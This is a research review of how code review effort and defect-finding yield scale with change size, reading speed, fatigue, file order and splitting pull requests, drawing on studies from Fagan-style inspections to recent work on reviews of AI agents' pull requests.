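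Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, counted the changes that developers made to their code during review, including some that no reviewer had asked for. They modelled 973 tasks from ConQAT, a tool for monitoring software quality. Tasks with more altered files and more altered text led to more changes during review. With the amount of altered text held constant, ten extra files raised the expected number of changes by about 60 percent. The model cannot show whether the number of changes per line rises or falls, because its form makes the expected number grow exponentially with each extra file. Unlike in the Lucent inspections, the choice of reviewer made no difference. ConQAT's developers attributed this to having worked together for years.

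*Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, examined 28,127 reviews of changes made in 2013 to Firefox and related Mozilla software. For each later bug fix, the study traced the lines that the fix removed back to the change that had last modified them, and counted the review of that change as having missed a bug. By this measure, 54 percent of the reviews missed at least one.

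Larger changes were more likely to contain a missed bug. In a regression that held the number of files and other factors constant, doubling the number of lines raised the probability by about seven percentage points. Reviewers with long queues of waiting reviews also missed more bugs, and experienced reviewers missed fewer. The regression explained only about 13 percent of the variation.

Kononenko and colleagues measured something close to residual defects, so their result is compatible with a constant yield. Suppose that at every size, reviewers are equally thorough and miss an average of one defect per hundred lines. If the defects are scattered at random, about 29 percent of 34-line changes will contain a missed defect, compared with about 97 percent of 340-line changes, because larger changes have more defects to miss.

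The 54 percent is also uncertain. Mozilla's bug tracker doesn't separate bugs from feature requests, so the researchers treated every entry as a bug. In a sample they checked by hand, 9 percent of the changes traced this way were false alarms, such as edits to comments or formatting.

The modern data contain few large changes. The median Mozilla change had 34 lines, and the researchers excluded the largest 5 percent, those over 650 lines. In the open source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the changes that developers reviewed before merging were no larger than 37 to 174 lines, depending on the project. Most of these changes were smaller than the size at which SmartBear thought reviewers started to struggle.

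### Measuring yield directly

The obvious way to measure yield is to plant a known number of defects in artifacts of different sizes and count how many of them reviewers find. Few such experiments exist. *First Come First Served*, the best-known recent study to use planted defects in modern code review, had people review two files, each containing one planted defect, to test whether the order of the files mattered. It did not vary the amount of code.

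Two independent reviews of the same artifact can provide an estimate of how many defects it contains, without planted defects. If two teams each find eight defects and four of them are the same, each team has found half of the other's defects. If each team has also found about half of all the defects, the artifact contains about 16. In some inspections in the Lucent experiment, two separate pairs reviewed the same code and usually found nearly the same number of defects, but the estimate also depends on how many of those defects were the same. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams are likely to find the easy defects, and this makes the share of defects found look higher than it is.

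A direct test would plant the same kinds of defects at the same density in artifacts of, for example, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 lines. One group of reviewers would stop when they felt finished, as reviewers normally do, and another would have to spend the same time per line at every size. If the share of defects found fell with size only in the first group, the cause would be that people spend too little time on large artifacts, and the effort needed to find a constant share would grow in proportion to size. If it fell in both groups, large artifacts would be harder to review per line, and the effort needed would grow faster than size.

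## Does slower reading restore the share of defects found?

Slower reading probably raises the share of defects that reviewers find, but only modestly at the speeds studied, and no study has cleanly separated the effect of speed from the effect of who is reading. Reviewers might find a smaller share of the defects in large artifacts simply because they read them faster. In the Lucent code reviews, effort grew roughly as size raised to the power 0.2. At that rate, a reviewer who spends an hour on 200 lines would spend about 95 minutes on 2,000 lines, reading six times as fast, at about 1,260 lines an hour. If speed alone explains the loss, reading at 200 lines an hour would restore the share found.

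### Authors checking their own programs

The best-known evidence comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a training course in which software professionals write ten programs and log the time, size and defects of each. From the seventh program on, they review their own design and then their code before compiling it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these programs, of 371 and 246, and found that review speed had a significant effect on the share of defects found, even after allowing for the developer's ability and other features of the process. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

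Kemerer and Paulk used both ordinary regression and mixed models. Ordinary regression treats every program as independent, but a developer who wrote four of the programs brought the same habits to all four. Mixed models account for the similarity between programs by the same developer.

Their main figures don't show how much slow reading helped, because fast readers also found many defects. Paulk's dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), compared slow and fast readers using data from the same course.

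| Review of the author's own work | Yield above 200 lines an hour | Yield at 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code in C | 42 percent | 52 percent |
| Code in C++ | 44 percent | 53 percent |
| Design, for programs in C | 48 percent | 67 percent |
| Design, for programs in C++ | 50 percent | 57 percent (difference not significant) |

Slow readers found about ten percentage points more of the code defects. Paulk saw no particular speed at which reviews became markedly better.

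He also tested speed and size together, in a regression on 616 C programs and another on 330 C++ programs:

yield = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × size + β₃ × coding time + β₄ × review time

Size is in thousands of lines, and both times are in hours per thousand lines. The coefficient on review time was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the language and on whether he removed outliers. Each extra hour of review per thousand lines therefore went with a yield two to four percentage points higher. Slowing from 200 lines an hour to 100 adds five hours per thousand lines, which corresponds to a yield 10 to 20 points higher. Size had no significant effect once the equation included review time.

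That last result is the main support for the idea that length does no harm by itself, but it is weak. For the C programs, the estimated effect of an extra thousand lines was a loss of seven points, with a 95 percent range from a loss of about 33 points to a gain of about 19. Data from course exercises cannot rule out a serious loss of yield on an artifact of several thousand lines. Together, the four variables also explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in code review yield. Many reviews caught either all the known defects or none, presumably because small programs contain few.

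Participants reviewed their own programs, so they already knew what the code was for. Most reviewers in the study by Gonçalves and colleagues had to work that out before they started. Because participants reviewed before compiling, some of the defects they caught were probably slips that the compiler would have reported seconds later. On the course, only the author looked for defects that a review had missed, so the true yields were probably lower than those recorded.

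### Where the recommended speeds come from

The limit of 200 lines an hour is older than these studies. Paulk takes it from the version of Fagan's inspection rules that later practitioners used. The limit is slightly lower than the rates Fagan published in 1976. Other organisations worked out their own rates.

| Setting | Who reads | Recommended speed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal inspection, preparation | Each of four inspectors, alone | About 100 lines an hour, at most 200 |
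| Formal inspection, meeting | Four inspectors together | About 125 lines an hour, at most 250 |
| PSP course | The author, alone | At most 200 lines an hour |
| Northrop Grumman, code reviews | Colleagues | 125 to 350 lines an hour |

A four-person inspection at the recommended speeds takes each person 18 hours per thousand lines, or 72 person-hours in all, compared with five hours for an author reading alone at 200 lines an hour.

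Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, based its guidelines on its own records. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) describes a model that relates effort per thousand lines to an inspection's effectiveness, fitted to several hundred inspections and the results of later testing. The company used the model to set preparation levels and inspection speeds. *Statistical quality control applied to code inspections* (Christenson, Huang and Lamperez, 1990) explains how developers of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch then tracked preparation effort and other measures on control charts. A control chart plots a measure over time between limits that mark its normal variation, so an unusually hasty inspection stands out. Bell Labs' abstract mentions data from more than 900 inspections.

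Controlling speed is appealing partly because a steady yield makes planning easier. The computer company Bull HN Information Systems (1999) recommended estimating the defects left for testing from the typical yield of past inspections.

The range for Northrop Grumman comes from *Controlling Peer Reviews During Software Development* (Welch and Tennant, 2008), which used records of more than 5,700 code reviews at the defence company's site in Melbourne, Florida. Welch and Tennant plotted defects found per thousand lines against lines read per hour. Both quantities are calculated from the size of the change, so the plot has the problem that El Emam and colleagues described for density and module size. A small change tends to show a high defect density and a slow reading speed even if reading slowly doesn't help reviewers find more defects. The same problem affects the Cisco data, from which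 CMCrossroads concluded that nobody should read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour.

### Speed and yield in company projects

Studies of yield in companies give much less consistent results than the course data. Paulk examined 162 code inspections from a project maintaining a high-reliability system, most of them by teams of four to eight. Inspections that went faster than the recommended 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the defects, and those that stayed within that rate found 61 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the effects of preparation speed, team size or code size.

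Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one made little difference. A simpler explanation is that these yields varied too much for us to learn much from them. Their standard deviation was about 41 percentage points, compared with about 48 if every inspection had found either all the defects or none, so most inspections probably found nearly all of them or almost none.

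The same data give a tighter estimate of the effect of size than the course does. With speed and team size held constant, the 95 percent range for the effect of an extra thousand lines on the yield is −11 to +17 points. Removing a few influential inspections widens the range to between −31 and +23 points.

Paulk also had data from a pilot project in which five programmers built 15 modules. Slower reading was associated with a higher yield in design reviews, design inspections and authors' own code reviews, but not in team inspections of code. Size had no significant effect on yield in any of the four. However, each comparison used data from just 11 to 14 reviews, and only two modules had more than 800 lines.

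In their 2018 Software Engineering Institute report, *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, Nichols, McHale and colleagues collected records from 35 projects at three companies. At two of the companies, developers reviewed their own code before a team inspected it.

| Company and review | Lines per recorded hour, excluding time fixing defects | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics, author's own review | 709 | 14 percent |
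| Avionics, team inspection | 214 | 68 percent |
| Business software, author's own review | 332 | 25 percent |
| Business software, team inspection | 64 | 65 percent |

Within each company, the slower activity found a far larger share of the defects. But it also had more readers, and different ones, so the table can't isolate the effect of speed. Between companies, though, slower reading didn't go with finding more. The business software teams inspected at less than a third of the avionics teams' speed and found a slightly smaller share. Authors at both companies found a much smaller share of their own defects than PSP participants did, perhaps because inspections and later testing turned up more of what they had missed.

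Nichols and colleagues also plotted the average yield of authors' reviews against average speed for projects at the business software company. About half of the average speeds were above 200 lines an hour, and none was above 500. Speed explained 8.7 percent of the variation in yield, and nothing after adjusting for the small number of projects. The fitted yield rose slightly, from 19 percent at 200 lines an hour to 23 percent at 400. Project averages can hide a real effect, because a project with some careful and some hurried reviewers ends up in the middle on both measures.

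### From a constant speed to a linear cost

Suppose, all the same, that yield depends on reading speed and on nothing else that changes with length. Speed is size divided by time, *r* = *N*/*t*. Holding the yield constant then means holding *r* constant, and the time needed is

*t* = *N*/*r*

At a fixed rate of 200 lines an hour, review time follows the scaling formula with an exponent of 1. The 200-line discount change takes one hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten, and a 20,000-line change takes 100.

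At the business software company, authors reviewing their own work spent an average of about 5.5 minutes finding and fixing each defect, in addition to the time they spent reading. The table adds this time, assuming 50 defects per thousand lines and that the review finds 60 percent of them, as in the discount change. It also shows a four-person inspection at the recommended speeds.

| Size | One reader at 200 lines an hour | Handling the defects found | Four-person inspection, without defect handling |
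|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 1 hour | 33 minutes | 14 person-hours |
| 2,000 lines | 10 hours | 5.5 hours | 144 person-hours |
| 20,000 lines | 100 hours | 55 hours | 1,440 person-hours |

Every column grows in proportion to size. The defect column would grow more slowly if large artifacts contain fewer defects per line, as the KOffice data suggest. One reader would need two and a half working weeks to read the 20,000 lines, or 25 days under Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day.

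The simple model in the first section makes the same assumption. At *r* lines an hour, its yield is 1 − e^(−*k*/*r*), with *k* about 183 as before. This gives 84 percent at 100 lines an hour, 60 percent at 200 and 37 percent at 400. Slowing from 200 to 100 lines an hour therefore adds 24 points in the model, compared with 10 to 20 in the PSP regressions, so the model probably overstates the benefit of extra time.

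### Would the same person find more by reading more slowly?

The PSP results support the linear argument only if slow reading caused the higher yields. The higher yields may partly explain the slower speeds instead, because finding defects takes time. Suppose two colleagues each read the discount change in an hour. One finds three of the ten defects and the other finds seven, and each defect takes another 5.5 minutes to deal with. Their recorded speeds will be 157 and 122 lines an hour, so the better reviewer will look slower even though both read at the same pace.

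Paulk divided the whole time logged for a review by the size of the program, so his data may have this problem. A rough calculation suggests it could be serious. His standard errors imply that review time varied by about three hours per thousand lines between programs. If reading speed had no effect, and each program had 30 to 50 defects per thousand lines that took 5.5 minutes each to handle, the handling time alone would make yield appear to rise by three to five points for each extra hour per thousand lines. Paulk found a rise of two to four points. The defect density and handling time are guesses for these programs, so this doesn't show that slow reading is useless, but his regression can't separate the effect of reading speed from the effect of handling time. An analysis that subtracted the time spent on defects, as Nichols and colleagues did when they calculated speeds, would be more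 informative.

Fast readers may also be less careful people. Paulk measured ability by the density of defects that testing found in each participant's first three programs, before the course introduced reviews. This reflects how cleanly someone writes code and had no detectable effect on the yield of code reviews, so controlling for it probably did little to remove differences in diligence. Mixed models help, but their estimate of the effect of speed can still partly reflect differences between people. At the business software company, projects whose developers were good at reviewing their own code also had effective inspections, and the yield of one kind of review explained 77.5 percent of the variation in the yield of the other. Nichols and colleagues attributed this to both using similar skills.

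Welch and Tennant tried to change how people reviewed. They sorted 106 reviewers into three groups by their review records. Thirteen were experienced, read at the best speeds and found the most defects. Fifty were also experienced but read fast and found significantly fewer, and the other 43 were newer and varied widely. Because the groups were sorted by performance, comparing them doesn't show that reading speed caused the difference in defects found. The company then paired weaker reviewers with strong ones, clarified its coding standards, improved its checklists and ran a training course.

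Between March 2007 and June 2008, the density of defects found rose by 56 percent, while overall review speed stayed stable. Reviewers evidently found more defects in the same number of hours when they knew what to look for, although more of them also moved into the recommended range of speeds. Quality probably improved by less than 56 percent, since comments were the most common type of defect in the company's records and bugs per release fell by 12 percent.

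Bias can also make slow reviews look less effective than they are, if people slow down for difficult code and its defects are harder to find. Paulk did find lower yields for programs that had taken longer to write per line.

Randomly assigning reading speeds would settle most of this question, but Kemerer and Paulk, Nichols and colleagues, and Welch and Tennant all studied reviewers who chose their own speeds. The closest to a randomised test is the compiler experiment at Lucent that Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reported in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers per team and found no significant difference in defect density, although the total hours of reading per line differed severalfold. They dropped some of the worst-performing arrangements during the experiment, which weakens the comparison, and four people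 reading quickly are not equivalent to one person reading slowly.

Reviewers in that experiment often had no defects in common, so each person probably found a small share, or they were looking for different things. This lack of overlap was one reason the researchers gave up on using shared finds to estimate the total number of defects.

Linear growth at constant yield requires only that the yield collapse above some speed, whatever the exact effect of speed below it. Such a speed must exist, because a reviewer who spends no time finds nothing. A team that can keep its yield at 400 lines an hour spends half as much time as a team that has to read at 200, but an artifact ten times larger takes either team ten times as long. Uncertainty about speed therefore mostly affects the constant *a* in the scaling formula. The exponent would rise above 1 if the necessary speed fell with size, so that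 a reviewer had to read fewer lines an hour in a 20,000-line artifact than in a 200-line one to find the same share of its defects. Paulk's data include too few large programs to rule that out.

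## Does splitting a large review into smaller ones solve the problem?

Splitting solves part of the problem. It limits effects that build up within one sitting, such as tiredness, and keeps total effort in proportion to size. It doesn't help reviewers find defects that show up only when they compare several parts, and it may make them worse at finding these if they spend no more time in total.

A developer could split the 2,000-line discount change into ten pull requests of 200 lines. Reviewers may do worse on a long change because they tire, neglect the files at the end of the list or can't keep so much code in mind. Smaller pull requests help with some of these problems more than others.

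### Tiredness and the 60-minute rule

SmartBear advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company gets the one-hour limit by dividing its maximum of 400 lines per review by its maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. Nobody measured how reviewers' performance changed during the hour. The article also says a decline after 60 to 90 minutes is "generally known", but it names no source.

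Baum and Schneider (2016), in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, do the same calculation in reverse. They combine limits on concentration and reading speed to conclude that one session can cover only a limited size. One of their two sources for fading concentration is the analysis of Lucent reviews in Nuremberg, which inferred fatigue without measuring it. Using the size limit and the time limit to support each other would be circular.

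The one measured curve of the average number of defects found over time is in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010). Reviewers found about one defect every ten minutes for roughly the first 60 minutes, and then the rate fell sharply. The data come from Dunsmore, Roper and Wood's *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, which was about defects that are hard to find because the evidence for them lies in several places, not about fatigue.

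The inspectors were 47 students, each working alone on Java code at about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of 90 minutes to two hours. By the time the curve drops, many had probably read all the code at least once, so the remaining defects were ones they had already missed. In the simple model of the discount change, a reviewer who finds six of the ten defects in the first hour finds only 2.4 in a second hour on the same lines, even without tiring.

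To test whether reviewers tire, a study has to give them new code as time passes. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) came close to this. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed a small change and then two large ones in random order. On average, they spent 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. Time fell by 31 percent and defects by 19 percent, so they found slightly more defects per minute in the later review. They seem to have stopped sooner rather than become worse at finding defects, although getting to know the program may also have made them faster.

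The number of defects people found had almost no correlation with how many hours they had already worked that day or how fresh they felt. But the whole experiment took a median of 84 minutes, so it provides little evidence about a full day of reviewing. Another 37 people dropped out during the large reviews and are not included in the averages.

If tiredness does matter, reviewers can take breaks without the author splitting the pull request. Fagan's teams spread long inspections over several sessions without the author dividing the work. Ten small pull requests reviewed back to back may be as tiring as one large one.

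### Files at the end of the list

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow the list. In slides on earlier research, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40 percent of their moves were to the next file in order.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a review affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 participants to review a change of five files, each between 44 and 63 lines long, and planted two defects in separate files. One was a discount rule that left out a case described in the comment above it. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into the wrong branch. They randomly chose which of the two defective files came first and which came last.

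| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | 34 of 56 (61 percent) | 18 of 50 (36 percent) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52 percent) | 24 of 56 (43 percent) |

The difference was statistically significant only for the missing case, where Fregnan and colleagues report 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it, so the chance of finding it fell by less, from 61 to 36 percent.

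Of the 50 participants who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that a missing "break" is a familiar pattern that reviewers can spot without fully understanding the code, while the missing case requires them to compare the code with its description.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. They counted a file as containing a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5 percent of files in position 30, a very weak effect. The rate was over 60 percent for pull requests with two or three files and 35 percent for those with ten.

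That is weak evidence against splitting. The measure counts more than half of all files as having missed bugs, so it probably reflects how often developers fix things in busy files, whoever reviewed them. A bug fix also doesn't show that the bug was present at the previous review. The same paper has more direct evidence from comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, the odds of a comment are about half as high for a file in a ten-file change as for one in a two-file change.

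Splitting a five-file change into five single-file reviews would put every file first in its own review, but the reviewer would still do the reviews in some order. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the 31 percent drop in time occurred between two separate reviews. Splitting may therefore cause reviewers to neglect the last change of the day instead of the last file of a change. Reordering the files also only changes which file is neglected, though authors can at least put the riskiest file first.

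### Keeping the code in mind

Baum and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study working memory, the short-term store people use while processing information. They knew which defects each change contained, so the experiment is also one of the few to measure yield directly at different sizes.

| Change | Lines shown | Average time | Lines per hour | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59 percent |
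| Large, more complex | 233 | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35 percent |
| Large, mostly moved code | 490 | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 35 percent |

This gap could arise because the small and large changes contained different defects, so Baum and colleagues also compared one kind of defect that appeared in both, a call that passed two values in the wrong order. In the small change, 76 percent of participants found it. Among those who reviewed the 490-line change as their first large review, only 36 percent found the first of its two swapped calls. Reviewers therefore probably do miss more defects in larger changes, but participants also read those changes more than twice as fast, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and reading speed.

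Forty-five participants took a memory test in which they remembered letters while doing sums. Those with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that required combining several pieces of code (a rank correlation of 0.24), but the correlation was about zero for all other defects. The drop in yield did not differ reliably between people with low and high scores, although low scorers should have had the biggest drop if overloaded memory was the cause. The researchers could not tell whether the larger changes had overloaded people or whether people had decided to make less effort.

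The order of the code might matter too. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour when related code was kept together and 7.0 when it was scattered. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they needed.

Splitting a review into independent parts should reduce how much the reviewer has to remember. But if the author puts a function in one pull request and the code that calls it in another, the reviewer has to remember what a single diff would have shown side by side.

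### Separating unrelated changes

Some changes are large because the author did two jobs at once, such as tidying old code while adding a feature. Developers complain about reviewing such changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2018) reports a controlled experiment on them with 28 participants, who were professional developers, doctoral students and master's students. Each participant first added three features to a 3,000-line arcade game to get to know it. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, which reorganised a method shared by the game's enemies and gave one enemy new behaviour. Half received it as one pull request and half as two. The researchers had planted three defects, so the 14 people in each group could find up to 42 between them.

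| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms, five comments, was statistically significant. In one false alarm, a participant reviewing the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, when others used it too. Screen recordings showed that participants with the combined change looked at less of the surrounding code.

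In a study by Di Biase and colleagues, splitting a change into two pull requests did not help reviewers find more defects. Reviewers with two pull requests also took longer to get from the first defect to the second, with a median of 375 seconds against 222 for those with one. The researchers attribute this to the effort of closing one pull request and getting to know another. The evidence for the delay is weak, because only six people in each group found a second defect and the difference was not statistically significant.

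In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers understood the purpose of the change equally well whether or not it was split. The earlier studies they review were more favourable to splitting. Tao and Kim found that students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when changes were separated, and Barnett and colleagues found that separation was associated with better understanding. The arcade game change in di Biase and colleagues' experiment was only 100 lines, probably too short to tire anyone, so the experiment shows the effect of separating two purposes rather than of shortening a long review.

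### What splitting costs

The author has to divide the work so that each part makes sense alone. In the discount change, if one part adds the box for typing in a code and a later part checks whether the code has expired, the author has to hide the box from customers until the check is live. If every part builds on the one before and waits 17 hours for a reviewer, ten parts spend about a week waiting. In the arcade game experiment, the researchers divided the work themselves, so the review times don't include the time this took.

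Baum and Schneider interviewed 24 software professionals and heard many complaints about very large changes. But they warn that very small changes create overhead and duplicate work, and recommend leaving each change at its "smallest natural size".

The reviewer pays a setup cost in every session to learn or recall what the change is for. With *N* lines in all, *L* lines per session, a setup time *s* and a reading speed *r*, the total time is

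time = (*N*/*L*) × *s* + *N*/*r*

Suppose setup takes ten minutes and the reviewer then reads 240 lines an hour. A 200-line session takes an hour, as in the original discount change.

| Lines per session | Length of session | 2,000 lines | 20,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 minutes | 15 hours | 150 hours |
| 200 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 400 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 9.2 hours | 92 hours |

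Shorter sessions take more time per line, but in every row an artifact ten times as large takes ten times as long to review. The number of sessions is proportional to the number of lines, so the scaling exponent stays at 1.

The total stays linear even if reviewing gets steadily harder within a session. Suppose tiredness adds *q* × *L*² to the time a session needs for the same yield. The total becomes

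time = *N* × (*s*/*L* + 1/*r* + *qL*)

The best session length is √(*s*/*q*), which doesn't depend on *N*. If *q* is 0.00025 minutes, the best session covers 200 lines and takes 70 minutes. Reviewing 2,000 lines then takes 12 hours in ten sessions, compared with 25 hours in one. For 20,000 lines, the figures are 117 hours and 1,750 hours. Splitting can therefore make review time grow linearly instead of superlinearly, provided the extra time depends only on session length.

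All of this assumes a constant yield, so splitting still leaves the shop's owner with 40 defects.

### Losses that remain

Splitting can make a review worse if the reviewer's total time is fixed. A colleague who reviews the 2,000-line change in one three-hour sitting spends ten minutes on setup and 170 minutes reading, at about 700 lines an hour. If the change is split into ten pull requests, setup takes 100 of the 180 minutes, and the colleague has to read 1,500 lines an hour to finish.

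The greatest benefit of splitting may be that reviewers spend more time. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change and between three and seven on the large ones. If a large change were split into ten pull requests, each needing its own approval, reviewers might give them closer to the attention they give small changes. The only direct evidence comes from di Biase and colleagues, whose participants spent no longer on two halves of a change than on the whole, but that change was already small.

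The linear formula also fails if the setup time for each part grows with the size of the whole artifact. If a reviewer needs one extra minute to recall each earlier part before starting a new one, ten parts add 45 minutes and 100 parts add more than 82 hours. A reviewer who skips this step may approve every part and still miss a defect that spans two of them, like the mismatch between discounts and refunds.

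## Which parts of review grow faster than length?

Reading at a constant speed takes time in proportion to length. A larger artifact takes more effort per line to review only if the reviewer also has work that grows faster than the reading, or has to catch a larger share of the defects. The work of checking how the parts fit together grows with the square of size if every part can affect every other, but roughly in proportion to size if each part affects only a few. To leave the same number of defects behind in a larger artifact, the reviewer has to catch a larger share of them. This also takes more effort per line, though in a simple model total effort grows as size raised to a power well below 2. The steepest measured growth is in formal proofs about software, some of which grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved.

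### Counting the interfaces

When a programmer changes one module, a self-contained part of a program, other modules that rely on it may stop working. Someone who changes *k* of a program's *m* modules has to check each changed module against the unchanged ones and against the other changed ones. The number of pairs is

*N* = *k*(*m* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2

The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes a model for estimating the effort of software projects, uses the formula to help explain why making small modifications to reused code takes disproportionate effort. In its example, a programmer changes two of ten modules. Each changed module has an interface with each of the eight unchanged ones, which makes 16 interfaces to check, and the two changed modules share one more. Changing 20 percent of the modules therefore means checking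 17 of the 45 interfaces, or 38 percent.

Suppose the online shop's program has 100 files, each of which is a module, and the discount change touches five. The table compares changes to this program with new programs, where *k* equals *m* because every file is new.

| New or changed files | Pairs to check in the 100-file shop | Pairs per changed file | Pairs to check in a new program of this size |
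|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 5 | 485 | 97 | 10 |
| 10 | 945 | 94.5 | 45 |
| 50 | 3,725 | 74.5 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49.5 | 4,950 |

In the existing shop, a change to 50 files needs 7.7 times as many checks as a change to five. Even a one-file change needs many checks, because that file could interact with 99 others. In a new program, going from five files to 50 multiplies the checks by more than 120. Interface checking therefore grows faster than the program when the whole program grows, but slightly more slowly than the change when the program's size is fixed.

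The formula assumes that every pair of modules shares an interface, but in most programs far fewer pairs do. If no file in the shop interacts with more than six others, the discount change needs at most 30 checks and a 50-file change at most 300. Under the same limit, a new program of 100 files would have at most 300 interfaces, since two files share each one, and a program of 1,000 files at most 3,000. The number of checks then grows at most linearly with the number of files. According to the manual, a modular, hierarchical structure also reduces the number of interfaces to check.

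COCOMO II's own estimates include only a mild version of the effect. The model adds effort for understanding unfamiliar code and checking its interfaces, and the amount depends on how well the code is structured. For a programmer who has never seen the code, the effort is as follows, as a percentage of the effort of writing all of it from scratch.

| Share of the code modified | Best-structured code | Worst-structured code |
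|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 100 percent |
| 100 percent | 110 percent | 150 percent |

Bad structure can raise the cost of a modification by about two-thirds, but the cost per modified line never rises with the amount modified.

For whole projects, the model estimates effort as 2.94 × size^*E* person-months, with size in thousands of lines. The manual uses an *E* of 1.15 for an average large project, so a project ten times larger takes about 14 times the effort. The estimate covers all development work, including coordination among the 20 or so people that a 100,000-line project needs. If any of that work grows with the square of size, it is probably a small part of the total. But like the Lucent review records, the data from the 161 projects behind the model show the effort people spent, which may be less than a thorough check would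 have taken.

### Defects spread over distant places

The shop's checkout code and refund code may each look correct on their own, even though its discounts and refunds don't match. This is an example of what researchers call delocalisation, which Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, defines as related information occurring in different artifacts or parts of a system. He describes it as a hurdle to understanding software, and so to inspecting it.

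Some defects involve two pieces of code. If a reviewer reads 2,000 lines in ten parts, and each piece is equally likely to be in any part, only one in ten of these defects has both pieces in the same part. With 20,000 lines in 100 parts, it is one in 100. Programmers usually keep related code together, so the real shares are higher, but they probably decrease in the same way as the number of parts grows.

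A reviewer could be sure to see every combination of two parts by reading the parts in pairs. Ten parts form 45 pairs, which take 90 hours at two hours a pair, compared with ten hours for reading straight through. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs, which take 9,900 hours, compared with 100 hours.

In practice, reviewers follow the connections between parts of a program. Programming tools list every place that uses a function or a value, so a reviewer can find where the checkout total is used in seconds. The work then depends on the length of the list. If the total has eight uses in both a small shop's program and a large one's, tracing it takes the same effort in both. If every new feature uses the total, the list gets longer as the program grows, and each change to the total takes longer to review.

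Lookups don't help when nothing in the code connects the two places. Suppose one file treats a discount code as valid until midnight where the customer lives, another treats it as valid until midnight at the shop's head office, and neither file refers to the other. Once someone has written down that codes expire at head-office midnight, the reviewer can check each file against that rule. For 100 files, that takes 100 checks, whereas comparing every pair of files would take 4,950. With *r* such rules, the number of checks is *r* times the number of files, which grows linearly as long as *r* doesn't increase with the size of the program.

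### How often reviewers point outside the change

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers' comments name existing code that the change didn't touch, which is one visible trace of this work. The study covers pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026 in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. A program picked out the files, functions and other items named in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. In one case, an AI agent had changed a file and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in a file outside the pull request.

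Farrag found that 6.5 percent of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories named something outside the change. To estimate how many of these matches were coincidences, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where only 1.1 percent of comments matched.

The odds that a comment pointed outside the change rose by a factor of 1.35 (95 percent range 1.15 to 1.59) for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. If 6.5 percent of comments in one repository point outside, about 8.6 percent would do so in a repository ten times larger. The rise was similar for pull requests without signs of AI authorship, with a factor of 1.41 compared with 1.40 for agents' pull requests in the 1,845 repositories that had both kinds. Reviewers of agents' work therefore don't seem to face a special problem in large repositories. One version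 of the comparison showed a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference disappeared when Farrag compared pull requests from the same repository and month.

This rise is much smaller than the count of all pairs would suggest. For a one-file change, that count goes from nine in a ten-file program to 99 in a 100-file program, an elevenfold increase, while the odds in Farrag's data rise by about a third. Each file may have only a few neighbours, however large the program is, or reviewers may not look much further in a large repository than in a small one, even if they should. Reviewers comment only when they find something to say, so the comments don't record every check, and the study didn't measure time.

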